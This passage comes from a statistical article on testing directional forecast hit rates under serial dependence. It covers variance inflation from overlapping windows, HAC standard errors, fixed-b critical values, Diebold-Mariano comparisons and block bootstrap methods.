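Engineers who reduce signals to single bits call this the arcsine law, as in *Covariance Recovery for One-Bit Sampled Data With Time-Varying Sampling Thresholds* (2022). *The effect of round-off error on long memory processes* (2011) treats taking the sign as an extreme form of rounding and notes that the law gives approximately $(2/\pi)\rho$ for weak correlations. Taking signs therefore preserves about 64% of a weak correlation and a larger share of a strong one.

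For 20-day windows, the correlation of the signs at lag $k$ is

$$\rho_k=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(1-\frac{k}{20}\right).$$

The correlation is 0.80 at lag 1 (equivalent to the 90% agreement between Monday's and Tuesday's windows), 0.33 at lag 10 and zero from lag 20 on. The 19 non-zero correlations sum to 6.81, so a constant call has a $V$ of $1+2\times6.81$, or about 14.6. Multiplying each correlation by $1-k/n$, where $k$ is the lag and $n$ is 250 calls, lowers $V$ to 14.3.

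The 250 calls are therefore equivalent to 17 or 18 independent ones. The standard error rises from 3.2 to 11.9 percentage points, and $z$ falls from 2.53 to about 0.67. A forecaster with no skill would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. To reach significance at the 5% level, the model would have needed about 175 hits, compared with 139 under the ordinary binomial test.

This correction assumes the model always made the same call. If its calls were balanced and had a 10% chance of switching each day, $V$ would be 5.5 and $z$ about 1.08, which is still far from significant. Readers can't tell from the hit rate alone which figure applies, so a published record needs to include the individual calls.

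For other horizons, a convenient approximation for a constant call is

$$V\approx2\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)H\approx0.73H,$$

if $H$ is more than a few periods and the record is much longer than $H$. Mostafa and colleagues' 365-day forecasts don't meet the second condition, with only about 245 starting days per stock. The full sum gives an effective sample size of about 1.7 for each stock under a coin-toss null.

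These figures are approximations, because real daily returns are not normal and volatile days cluster. Sums of returns over 20 days are closer to normal than single-day returns are. A market with a strong upward drift departs further from the assumptions behind these figures, but 50% would also be the wrong null hypothesis in that case.

### From variance inflation to false positives

Under a true null hypothesis, the binomial $z$ should have a standard deviation of 1. With dependent hits, its standard deviation is $\sqrt V$. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects if $z$ exceeds 1.645, so with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, its true size is approximately

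$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt V}\right).$$

For a two-sided test the size is $2[1-\Phi(1.96/\sqrt V)]$.

| Outcomes | Calls | $V$ | One-sided size | Two-sided size |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two states, autocorrelation 0.8 | Constant | 9.0 | 29% | 51% |
| Two states, autocorrelation 0.8 | Balanced, equally persistent | 4.6 | 22% | 36% |
| Two states, autocorrelation 0.8 | Balanced, no pattern | 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
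| 20-day returns, 250 days | Constant | 14.3 | 33% | 60% |
| 20-day returns, 250 days | Balanced, 10% chance of switching | 5.5 | 24% | 40% |

Mild dependence, with a $V$ of only 1.65, doubles the size of a one-sided test from 5% to 10%. As $V$ grows, the one-sided size approaches 50%, because an unskilled forecaster is as likely to score above chance as below it, and almost any score above chance then looks significant. The two-sided size approaches 100%. These figures rely on the normal approximation, which is rough when the effective sample size is below about 20.

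### Comparing the theory with simulations

Pesaran and Timmermann measured these false positives by simulation in a 2006 working paper, later published as *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multicategory Variables* (2009). They generated two unrelated series, so every rejection was a false positive. Each series followed a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value is $\varphi$ times the previous one plus normally distributed noise. They set $\varphi$ to 0, 0.5 or 0.8 and sorted the values into two, three or four equally likely categories. They ran 2,000 simulations for each setting, with samples of 20, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 observations.

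The theory can predict the results for two categories. Cutting an autoregressive series at its median is the same as taking signs, so the categories have an autocorrelation of $(2/\pi)\arcsin(\varphi^k)$. If both series are equally persistent, the product rule squares this, and

$$V=1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\varphi^k\right)^2 .$$

The table compares the size implied by this $V$ with the simulated size of the uncorrected chi-squared test at 1,000 observations. Biermann repeated the simulations with 10,000 runs per setting and added a $\varphi$ of 0.95.

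| $\varphi$ | $V$ | Predicted size | Pesaran and Timmermann | Biermann |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 8.5% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 23.4% | 23.4% | 22.5% |
| 0.95 | 10.6 | 55% | – | 53.9% |

The agreement is about as close as simulation error allows. The Pesaran–Timmermann statistic itself gave similar sizes of 5.1%, 9.7% and 24.6%. Across all sample sizes and numbers of categories, the uncorrected chi-squared test rejected in 7–10% of samples when $\varphi$ was 0.5, and mostly in 20–30% when it was 0.8. Pesaran and Timmermann got very similar results with a second-order process. Their corrected tests generally had rejection rates close to 5%, except in small samples.

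A $\varphi$ of 0.8 gives a $V$ of 2.7, compared with 4.6 for the two-state market, because here 0.8 is the autocorrelation of the underlying values. When those values are sorted into two categories, the lag-one autocorrelation falls to 0.59. A persistence figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which series it describes.

The lag-one autocorrelation is also a poor guide to the total inflation. Biermann tested Tavaré's correction, which uses only lag one, and found that at a $\varphi$ of 0.95 the corrected test still rejected a true null hypothesis about 20% of the time. Biermann suspected numerical trouble in estimating the persistence. The arcsine law suggests a simpler reason, which is that the up-or-down categories of an autoregressive series do not form a two-state Markov chain, and their correlations fade more slowly than the lag-one value implies. The lag-one value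 is 0.80 in both series, which gives a $V$ of 4.5, but the true $V$ is 10.6. Dividing by 4.5 leaves an inflation of about 2.3, which gives the test a size of 20%.

Biermann's thesis describes one figure as showing that the test rejects too often even when only one of the two series is persistent. This conflicts with the product rule, because Tavaré's formula, which the thesis uses, gives an inflation factor of 1 in that case. Both series were probably persistent in that simulation too, as they were in the thesis's other simulations.

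Biermann also tested real data, using five years of weekly prices for two beers and two shampoos from a Chicago supermarket. With prices sorted into low, medium and high, an uncorrected test found a relation in three of the four beer–shampoo pairs, while Pesaran and Timmermann's corrected test found none. Prices stay high or low for weeks, and two series that change slowly can easily seem to move together over 272 weeks. When Biermann sorted week-to-week price changes instead, the two tests gave the same result for every pair.

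### Why a larger sample does not cure the error

Dependence inflates the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt V$, which settles at a constant as the record grows because the true and binomial standard errors both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For an unskilled forecaster who makes 20-day forecasts daily, the binomial $z$ has a standard deviation of about 3.8 after one year and the same after ten.

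In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, the error even grew with sample size. With two categories and a $\varphi$ of 0.8, the uncorrected test rejected in 15% of samples of 20 observations, 20% of samples of 50, and 23–25% of samples of 500 or 1,000. The factor $1-k/n$ lowers $V$ in short records, as does estimating the averages from the same few observations. Both effects fade as $n$ rises.

A longer record is still better evidence, provided the standard error is right. Over ten years, or 2,500 daily calls, the correct standard error for a constant 20-day call is 3.8 percentage points. A hit rate of 58% would then have a $z$ of 2.1, which is reasonable evidence against a 50% null, whereas the binomial formula would give a $z$ of 8.0.

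The next table shows what happens when the forecaster instead makes more forecasts within the same period. The forecaster makes the same constant call throughout, and only the frequency of the calls changes. The 20-day horizon and the 250 trading days are those of the running example. Returns within the day are also assumed to be independent and normal.

| Frequency of calls | Calls | $V$ | Effective sample size | One-sided size |
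|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every 20 days | 13 | 1.0 | 13 | 5% |
| Every 5 days | 50 | 3.0 | 17 | 17% |
| Daily | 250 | 14.3 | 17.5 | 33% |
| Seven times a day | 1,750 | 99 | 17.6 | 43% |

Going from 13 separate windows to 50 overlapping ones adds a little information, because the extra windows cover movements that cross the boundaries between the original 13. Adding more windows after that provides almost no new information. The last two rows have practically the same effective sample size, but the binomial test treats the 1,750 calls as seven times as much evidence as the 250.

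## Correcting the standard error with HAC estimators

The values of $V$ in the previous section came from assumptions about returns and calls. Usually an evaluator has to estimate the dependence from the record itself, and the standard tool is a heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (HAC) standard error. Heteroskedasticity means that the variance changes over time. A consistent estimate approaches the true value as the record grows, but many forecasting records are too short for this to help much, so the details of the calculation matter.

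### From a list of hits to a standard error

Let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the hits and misses and $\bar h$ the hit rate. The estimated autocovariance at lag $k$ is

$$\hat\gamma_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}(h_t-\bar h)(h_{t-k}-\bar h).$$

A HAC estimator adds up these autocovariances over the first $M$ lags, with a weight $w_k$ on each:

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{M}w_k\,\hat\gamma_k.$$

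The result is an estimate of the long-run variance. Dividing it by $\hat\gamma_0$ gives an estimate of $V$. The corrected standard error of the hit rate is $\hat\omega/\sqrt n$, and the evaluator divides $\bar h-p_0$ by it, as in the ordinary $z$ test. The evaluator must still choose the weights, the number of lags and the critical value.

This version tests the hit rate against a fixed $p_0$. If the luck rate depends on how often the forecaster says "up", a regression is more suitable. Code each "up" as 1 and each "down" as 0, for the outcomes $y_t$ and the calls $x_t$, and fit

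$$y_t=\alpha+\beta x_t+u_t.$$

The slope $\beta$ is the share of rises after "up" calls minus the share of rises after "down" calls. In the earlier table of 250 forecasts, those shares are 62.5% and 50%, so the slope is 0.125. Its ordinary $t$-ratio is 1.62, compared with 1.61 for the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic.

The HAC correction for the slope uses the same sum of autocovariances, with the series $(x_t-\bar x)\hat u_t$ in place of the hits, where $\hat u_t$ is the regression residual. If $\hat\omega_z^2$ is the estimated long-run variance of that series, the standard error of the slope is

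$$\frac{\hat\omega_z}{\sqrt n\;\bar x(1-\bar x)}.$$

A forecaster who always makes the same call has no slope to estimate, so only the first version is available.

In 2004, Harding and Pagan proposed a test for pairs of binary states that can each be persistent. They wanted to know whether business cycles are synchronised, meaning that two economies are in recession together more often than unrelated economies would be. Pesaran and Timmermann note that with two categories, their HAC statistic corresponds to this test. The test also suits bull and bear markets, with a classifier's labels as one series and a reference chronology as the other.

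### Equal weights for overlapping windows

If returns are independent and the horizon is $H$, the autocorrelations of the hits are zero from lag $H$ on. This suggests including only the first $H-1$ lags, each with a weight of 1. Econometricians usually name this estimator after Hansen and Hodrick, for their 1980 work on currency forecasts. For the 20-day forecasts, it uses 19 lags. With the true autocovariances, it would give exactly the $V$ of 14.6 that applies to a long record of constant calls.

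When the autocovariances are estimated, the sum can be far from its true value, or even negative. In the 16-day example from the start, a constant five-day call produced three hits, five misses and four hits. If each day's move is a fair coin toss, the true $V$ is about 3.5, but the equal-weight estimate with four lags is 1.2. With six lags, the estimate would be −0.6, which has no real square root and so gives no standard error.

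The estimate can turn negative because the deviations from $\bar h$ sum to zero. If hits come in long runs, the autocovariances at short lags are positive, so some at longer lags must be negative. The estimate is negative if the sum stops at a lag where the negative terms outweigh the positive ones.

*Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports how often the long-run variance estimate is negative when an evaluator compares two forecasters. At a horizon of six periods, the estimate was negative in more than 40% of simulated samples of eight forecasts and about 20% of samples of 16, but rarely in samples of 64. Earlier simulations had made the problem look negligible because they went no further than two periods ahead. Harvey and colleagues also cite two applied studies that got negative estimates, with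 18 and 24 forecasts at horizons of five or six periods.

An evaluator needs a rule for negative variance estimates. Diebold and Mariano, whose test for comparing forecasters uses the same equal weights, suggested treating a negative estimate as zero. The test statistic is then infinite, and a two-sided test rejects automatically. This is a poor rule if the estimate is negative in a fifth of samples, because every such sample becomes a positive finding. Counting those samples as non-rejections avoids the false positives but can reduce power. Using $\hat\gamma_0$ alone ignores the dependence in the samples where it was hard to measure. An estimator that cannot be negative is better than any of these rules.

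### Declining weights and the bias they bring

Newey and West's estimator, from 1987, is the most familiar one of this kind. Its weights decline in a straight line:

$$w_k=1-\frac{k}{M+1}.$$

With 19 lags, the first autocovariance has a weight of 0.95 and the last has a weight of 0.05.

The Newey–West estimate can't be negative because it is a sum of squares divided by a positive number. Suppose a window of $M+1$ calls slides along the record, hanging over both ends, and at each position we add up the deviations from $\bar h$ inside the window and square the total. Two calls that are $k$ apart fall in the same window at $M+1-k$ positions, so the sum of the squares contains the product of their deviations $M+1-k$ times in each order. Dividing the sum of squares by $n(M+1)$ therefore gives exactly the Newey–West estimate.

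The declining weights also shrink autocovariances that are really there. In the 20-day example, they turn the true $V$ of 14.6 into

$$1+2\sum_{k=1}^{19}\left(1-\frac{k}{20}\right)\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(1-\frac{k}{20}\right)\approx10.1.$$

The standard error is then 17% too small, even if the evaluator knows every autocovariance. The next table shows how the error changes with the number of lags. It uses the true autocovariances for a constant call and leaves out the factor $1-k/n$, which has little effect.

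| Weights | Lags | $V$ recovered | Standard error, 250 calls | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 19 | 14.6 | 12.1 points | none |
| Newey–West | 39 | 12.4 | 11.1 points | 8% |
| Newey–West | 19 | 10.1 | 10.0 points | 17% |
| Newey–West | 6 | 5.1 | 7.1 points | 41% |
| Binomial formula | 0 | 1.0 | 3.2 points | 74% |

The row with six lags matters because software often sets the number of lags from the sample size. Pesaran and Timmermann, for example, made it proportional to the cube root of the sample size, which is about 6.3 for a sample of 250. Such a rule doesn't adjust for the 20-day horizon. Someone who reports "Newey–West standard errors" without the number of lags may have corrected less than a third of the inflation in the variance.

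The forecast horizon sets only a minimum for the number of lags. Vávra (2015), in *On a Bootstrap Test for Forecast Evaluations*, objects to tying the lags to the horizon because forecast errors stop being correlated at lag $H$ only if the forecasting model is correct and its parameters are known. Persistent states are another reason to use more lags. In the earlier market where bull and bear phases last 100 and 50 weeks on average, $V$ for a constant call is about 66. The cube-root rule gives ten lags for 1,000 weeks, and Newey–West weights with ten lags give a $V$ of only about 10. The standard error is then about 60% too small, even if each forecast is for just one week ahead.

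Estimating the hit rate lowers the Newey–West estimate further, because deviations from the record's own hit rate are smaller than deviations from the true one, and this reduces every estimated autocovariance. For 250 constant 20-day calls, the average estimate with 19 lags is about 8.8 rather than 10.1. An evaluator who tests a fixed $p_0$ can avoid this part of the bias by using $h_t-p_0$ in the autocovariances, since $p_0$ is the true hit rate under the null hypothesis.

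### Critical values that allow for the estimate

The usual critical values, 1.645 and 1.96, are derived as if the estimated long-run variance were the true one. Let $b$ be the width of the lag window as a fraction of the record. As Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse (2021) explain in *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility*, the standard theory assumes that $b$ shrinks to zero as the record grows, so that the error in the estimate vanishes. But in any actual record $b$ is above zero. With 19 lags and 250 calls, it is 20/250, or 0.08.

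Kiefer and Vogelsang instead derived the test statistic's distribution with $b$ held fixed, so the resulting critical values are called "fixed-b". The distribution has heavier tails than the normal and depends on both $b$ and the weights. For Newey–West weights and $b = 0.08$, the 5% critical value is about 2.20 for a two-sided test and 1.82 for a one-sided test. If the window is as long as the record, the two-sided value is about 4.8.

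Fixed-b critical values account for the randomness of the estimate and the use of the sample hit rate, but not for the shortfall caused by the declining weights. In the 20-day example with 19 lags, a two-sided test would have a size of roughly 14% with a critical value of 1.96 and 10% with 2.20. With 39 lags and the matching critical value of 2.44, the size would be about 7%, compared with 60% for the uncorrected binomial test. A longer window thus brings the size closer to the nominal 5% but requires a larger critical value.

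The weighted periodogram is another estimator that can't be negative. It averages the strength of the $m$ slowest waves in the series, which complete one, two and so on up to $m$ cycles over the record. Each wave contributes two squared terms, one for its sine and one for its cosine, so the test statistic approximately follows Student's $t$ distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With three waves, the two-sided 5% critical value is 2.45. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) applied this method to forecast comparisons, and Harvey and colleagues found that it had the best size and power among the alternatives they simulated for small samples and long horizons.

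Both methods assume that the variance is constant. Demetrescu and colleagues show that the fixed-b distribution changes if it isn't. They compared professional forecasts of US output and inflation from 1969 to 2017 with simple alternatives. The economy became much less volatile in the 1980s. Critical values that allowed for changing volatility gave convincing evidence that the professionals were better, particularly for the current quarter. The ordinary critical values gave noticeably weaker evidence, so correcting a test can also strengthen a result.

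This matters less for hit rates than for squared errors. The variance of a hit depends only on the probability of a hit, so if that probability stays near 50%, the variance stays near 0.25 in both calm and turbulent markets. The persistence of hits can still change, for instance if a choppy market gives way to a long rally, and then a single estimate of the long-run variance has to cover two regimes.

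### Adding past calls and outcomes to the regression

Instead of correcting the standard error for dependence, an evaluator can try to remove the dependence from the regression. Suppose that each regression error is $\varphi$ times the previous one plus an independent shock $\varepsilon_t$. Subtracting $\varphi$ times yesterday's equation from today's gives

$$y_t=\alpha(1-\varphi)+\beta x_t-\varphi\beta x_{t-1}+\varphi y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t.$$

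A regression that includes yesterday's call and yesterday's outcome needs no further correction, because the remaining error is independent over time. More complicated dependence requires more lags. Pesaran and Timmermann call adding these lags dynamic augmentation, and they use the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of terms, to choose up to four. They also combine it with HAC standard errors, in case the lags don't remove all the dependence.

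The next table shows how often each method rejected a true null hypothesis in their simulations. The simulations used two categories and an autocorrelation of 0.8 in the underlying series, and the tests had a nominal level of 5%. The HAC columns use Newey–West weights.

| Sample size | No correction | HAC only | Lags only | Lags and HAC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 15.3% | 15.0% | 8.3% | 9.5% |
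| 50 | 23.4% | 12.9% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 23.5% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 24.5% | 7.6% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.7% | 5.8% |

HAC standard errors alone roughly halved the rejection rate at 100 observations and barely changed it at 20. Adding lags brought the rejection rate close to 5% in every sample except the smallest. Using HAC errors with the lags made almost no further difference, but the simulated series were simple enough for a few lags to capture nearly all of the dependence. Outcomes with overlapping windows or long market states are harder to handle.

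Correcting the standard error doesn't recover the information lost to serial dependence. Pesaran and Timmermann also simulated forecasts that were weakly related to outcomes, with a correlation of 0.2 between the shocks to the two series. With 500 observations, the test using lags and HAC errors detected the relation 82% of the time when the series had no autocorrelation and 44% of the time when their autocorrelation was 0.8. The uncorrected test's detection rate was higher, at 72%, only because that test rejects too often whether or not the series are related.

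Augmentation also changes the meaning of the slope, which now measures what a call adds to the information in the last outcome. A persistence forecast repeats that outcome, so $x_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ are the same variable and the regression can't separate them. This is an advantage for someone who wants to know whether a classifier beats persistence, because a forecaster whose only skill is recognising the current state will get no credit.

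All this assumes that yesterday's outcome is known today, which isn't true of 20-day forecasts. The outcome of a forecast made at yesterday's close depends on today's return and those of the next 19 days. Including that outcome in the regression therefore uses information that no forecaster had. A model that predicts the coming week well may then appear useless, because yesterday's outcome already reflects that week's returns.

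The test can also produce false positives. Let $R_t$ be the total return over the 20 days after day $t$, and $r_t$ the return on day $t$ itself. Then

$$R_t=R_{t-1}-r_t+r_{t+20}.$$

For a given value of yesterday's window, a higher return today means a lower return in the new window. If returns are independent, a forecaster who says "down" after every rise and "up" after every fall makes calls that have no predictive value but are related to $-r_t$. The augmented regression would therefore tend to give this forecaster a positive slope, and a trend follower, whose calls are equally uninformative, a negative one.

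A safer version includes only outcomes that have already settled. At the close of day $t$, the most recent one is $y_{t-20}$, from the forecast made 20 days earlier. The regression then tests whether the call adds to what was known when the forecaster made it. The errors are still serially correlated because neighbouring windows overlap, so the regression still needs HAC standard errors with at least 19 lags.

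### Professional forecasts of economic growth

Pesaran and Timmermann applied these tests to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities for ranges of US economic growth. They used quarterly surveys from early 1992 to the second quarter of 2005 and took the range with the highest probability as the forecast. The ranges were below 2%, 2–3%, 3–4% and above 4%, and they also merged these into three or two categories.

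The statistics below are for forecasts of growth in the current year. With two categories, each statistic is roughly the square of a $t$-ratio. The critical values come from Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations for 50 observations.

| Categories | No correction | Lags added | HAC | 5% critical value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 44.9 | 21.0 | 41.4 | 15.3 |

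Without a correction, the forecasts appear informative with two, three or four categories. After either correction, the evidence is significant at the 5% level only with four. For growth in the following year, the uncorrected test is significant at that level only with three categories, and that result also loses significance after correction.

Pesaran and Timmermann conclude that the forecasters could tell the finer ranges apart and that merging them discards information. That is plausible, since the HAC statistic of 41.4 is far above its critical value. But in their simulations with four categories and 50 observations, the test with added lags rejected a true null hypothesis 9–13% of the time, so that test's statistic of 21.0 is weaker evidence than it looks.

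The survey also illustrates the problem of unsettled outcomes. Its growth forecasts are for calendar years, so four consecutive surveys cover the same year. If outcomes in different years were independent, repeating each one four times would produce an autocorrelation of 0.75 from one quarter to the next. Pesaran and Timmermann report 0.8 for the main component of their outcome series. The 54 surveys cover only 14 years, and for most surveys the previous quarter's outcome was still unknown when the forecasters replied.

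Samples of this size are common in economics, and researchers are still developing better tests for them. Bürgi (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts*, proposes a test for small samples with serial dependence and reports that it trades off size and power better than existing tests in simulations. Bürgi also proposes a second test that gives more weight to extreme events, and applies both to euro–dollar exchange rate forecasts from a survey by Germany's ifo Institute. The forecasts were accurate and profitable in some cases, but they did not beat a simple time-series model.

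### Comparing two systems on the same outcomes

The same standard errors can be used to compare two forecasters. Diebold and Mariano's test, published in 1995, starts from the loss differential $d_t$, which is the difference between the two forecasters' scores on outcome $t$. If $\bar d$ is its average and $\hat\omega$ the square root of its estimated long-run variance, the statistic is

$$DM=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{\hat\omega}.$$

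The score can be a squared error, the score of a probability forecast, or a hit. With hits, $d_t$ is 1 if only the first forecaster was right, −1 if only the second was, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong, so $\bar d$ is the difference between their hit rates.

Suppose two models each make 250 daily forecasts. On 40 days only the first model is right, and on 25 days only the second is, so the first is more accurate by six percentage points. If the outcomes are independent, $DM$ is 1.87. McNemar's test, which uses only the 65 disagreements, gives 1.86. But it assumes that the disagreements are independent of each other, which may not be true when the forecast windows overlap.

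How much the overlap matters depends on when the models disagree. Write calls and outcomes as $+1$ and $-1$ again, and let $q_t$ be half the difference between the two calls. It is 0 if they agree and $\pm1$ if they don't, so $d_t=q_ty_t$. If neither model has any skill and rises and falls are equally common, the product rule from the previous section gives

$$\rho_k=g_y(k)\,\frac{E[q_tq_{t+k}]}{E[q_t^2]}.$$

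If disagreements are scattered without pattern and each model is equally likely to be the one saying "up", $V$ is 1 regardless of the overlap. If the models disagree in a few long spells, with the same model saying "up" throughout each spell, $V$ can be nearly as high as for a single model that never changes its call. For example, if the benchmark always says "up", a run of "down" calls from the other model makes the loss differential persistent.

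For small samples, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed multiplying the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2H+H(H-1)/n}{n}}$$

and using critical values from Student's $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The factor approximately corrects the bias of the equal-weight variance estimate. For 250 daily calls at a 20-day horizon, it is 0.92. With 44 forecasts and a horizon of eight periods, it is 0.83.

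Vávra describes the improvement from this adjustment as only marginal. In simulations of two equally accurate forecasters whose errors had an autocorrelation of 0.8, the Diebold–Mariano test with Newey–West weights rejected equal accuracy about 30% of the time in samples of 50 and about 20% of the time in samples of 200, at a nominal level of 10%. A bootstrap version, which simulates the critical values from a model of the errors, rejected 9–11% of the time. In real data on US housing starts from 1983 to 2012, the ordinary test gave p-values of 1–4% for the difference in accuracy between professional forecasts and a simple autoregression across all four horizons, while the bootstrap gave 6–14%.

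### When the loss differential is very persistent

Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, examine the effect of even greater persistence. In their simulations, the outcome is the sum of a constant, a slowly changing predictor and noise. One forecaster uses the predictor but leaves out the constant, while the other knows the constant but ignores the predictor. The size of the constant determines which forecaster is more accurate, and the predictor's autocorrelation, $\varphi$, controls how persistent the loss differential is.

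The table shows rejection rates for samples of 100, using Newey–West weights and fixed-b critical values at the nominal 5% level. In the "unequal" columns, the first forecaster's expected squared error is 1 lower than the second's.

| $\varphi$ | Equal accuracy, 3 lags | Unequal, 3 lags | Equal accuracy, 99 lags | Unequal, 99 lags |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.7% | 99.5% | 4.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% | 62.9% |
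| 0.75 | 9.8% | 33.6% | 6.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.95 | 44.7% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 17.6% |

With a $\varphi$ of 0.9, the test rejects more often when the forecasters are equally good than when one is better. A longer window reduces the false positives but doesn't restore the power. Coroneo and Iacone show that this problem arises generally when persistence is close to 1 relative to the length of the record. The average loss differential then does not stabilize within the sample, and no choice of window allows the test to distinguish a true null from a false one. The same $\varphi$ may cause no problem in a much longer record.

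Power falls in the table partly because a more persistent predictor also varies more in this simulation. The standard deviation of the loss differential is about four times as large at a $\varphi$ of 0.9 as at zero, while the gap in accuracy stays at 1. Hits can't become more variable in this way, so tests of differences in hit rates should lose power somewhat more slowly. The false positives come from the persistence itself and also occur with hits.

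A naive benchmark can make the loss differential strongly autocorrelated even if the tested forecaster's errors are not. Coroneo and Iacone compared a simple autoregression for euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2% over 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, the average squared error was 0.14 for the autoregression and 1.42 for the constant, and the loss differential had an autocorrelation of 0.86. With a periodogram estimate that used the two lowest frequencies, the test statistic was 2.14, below the 5% critical value of 2.78. Using more frequencies made the difference significant, but those settings produce false positives under strong dependence.

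Coroneo and Iacone attribute this to a lack of power. They point out that a good forecaster may find it harder to beat a poor benchmark convincingly than to beat a competitor that is nearly as good, because the poor benchmark makes the same mistake for years. A cautious result may also be warranted, because inflation was below 2% for much of the decade and the 44 quarters therefore contain only a few separate episodes on which the two forecasts could differ. The autoregression was clearly more accurate in that decade, but the record is weaker evidence of how the two would compare in another one.

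Coroneo and Iacone recommend checking the persistence of the loss differential before relying on the test, for instance with a unit root test, which is used to detect a series that never returns to a fixed average. Unit root tests also have little power in short samples, so failing to reject a unit root is more a warning than proof of one. Coroneo and Iacone also mention sequential tests as a promising alternative that requires no assumption about the form of the dependence. These tests require scores with fixed upper and lower limits, so they can be applied to hits but not to squared errors on inflation. In their simplest form, they also require each outcome to be known before the next forecast, so overlapping windows remain a difficulty.

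## Resampling blocks of time

A bootstrap estimates the precision of a hit rate by simulation. The evaluator draws a new record at random from the actual one, calculates its hit rate, repeats this thousands of times and measures how much the hit rates vary. In the ordinary bootstrap, each new record consists of $n$ individual hits and misses, drawn with replacement. Every draw has probability $\bar h$ of being a hit, whatever came before it, so the resampled hit rate has the binomial variance, $\bar h(1-\bar h)/n$. For the 250 daily forecasts with a hit rate of 58%, this gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, while the true value for a constant 20-day call is 11.9.

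According to *Controlling False Discovery Rates under Cross-Sectional Correlations* (2021), the ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent under serial correlation, so it does not approach the right answer even as the record grows longer. Block bootstraps, which draw runs of consecutive observations, are consistent if the autocorrelation falls toward zero as the time between observations increases.

### Three ways to draw blocks

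The moving-block bootstrap has five steps:

1. Choose a block length, $L$.
2. List every run of $L$ consecutive calls. There are $n-L+1$ of them, and they overlap.
3. Draw $n/L$ of these blocks at random, with replacement, and join them end to end.
4. Calculate the hit rate of the new record.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form an interval.

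The 16-day example from the start had twelve calls, with three hits followed by five misses and four hits. With $L=4$ there are nine blocks, containing 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 hits, and each resampled record joins three of them. The average hit rate across the blocks is 44%, compared with 58% in the actual record. The block average is lower because calls near either end belong to fewer blocks, and in this record those calls are hits.

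The circular bootstrap avoids this by joining the end of the record to its beginning. That adds three blocks, each with four hits. Every call now belongs to four blocks, so the average is 58% again. The standard error is 22 points, compared with 14 from the ordinary bootstrap.

The stationary bootstrap uses blocks of random length. The evaluator starts at a random call. After each call, the evaluator moves to the next one with probability $1-1/L$ or jumps to a new random place with probability $1/L$, so blocks average $L$ calls. This avoids joins at regular intervals. However, Lahiri concluded in 1999 that the moving and circular versions, which use fixed-length blocks, are more accurate for statistics that include an estimated standard error.

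### Keeping the pairs together or breaking them

To put an interval around the hit rate $\bar h$, the evaluator resamples blocks of forecast–outcome pairs. Each forecast stays with its own outcome because the interval should reflect how much the forecaster's accuracy would vary in similar periods. The same resamples can be used to test the hit rate against a fixed $p_0$. The p-value is the share of resampled hit rates that exceed $\bar h$ by at least $\bar h-p_0$.

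A test of no skill can instead break the pairing between calls and outcomes, to estimate how often they would match by luck. Shuffling the calls one at a time would do this, but would also break up runs of the same call. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2021) uses such shuffles to test whether a sequence of successes and failures is independent over time. It found no significant departure from independence in the daily ups and downs of any of 30 Dow Jones stocks from 2000 to 2019, after correcting for the number of tests, but a strong departure in one-minute moves of the Dow index in 2010. Shuffling single calls is therefore reasonable for forecasts of the next day's direction, but not for 20-day forecasts made daily, because the periods they cover overlap.

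Two methods break the pairing between calls and outcomes but keep the runs. The first leaves the outcomes in order and resamples the calls in blocks. The second shifts the whole series of calls by some number of days and moves the calls that fall off the end back to the start. Each shift gives a hit rate, and the p-value is the share of shifts, including the actual alignment, with a hit rate at least as high as that of the actual alignment.

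A record of 250 days has 250 alignments, but when calls and outcomes are persistent, neighbouring alignments give nearly the same hit rate, so they amount to far fewer separate comparisons. Small shifts also raise the p-value, because a good forecaster still scores well at them. After a shift of five days, for example, a 20-day forecast is compared with a window that still contains 15 of the right days.

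Both methods require calls that vary. If a forecaster always says "up", every shift gives the same hit rate, and only the interval or the test against a fixed $p_0$ can be used. Like the product rule for $V$, both methods also assume that an unskilled forecaster's calls are unrelated to the whole outcome series, including past outcomes.

With several stocks, the evaluator should apply the same shift or draw the same dates for all of them, because companies are exposed to common shocks. Ritzwoller and Romano suggest using the same permutation for every stock for this reason. For Birbeck and Cliff's hourly trades, a block would contain the trades in all four stocks over a run of consecutive hours.

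### How long the blocks should be

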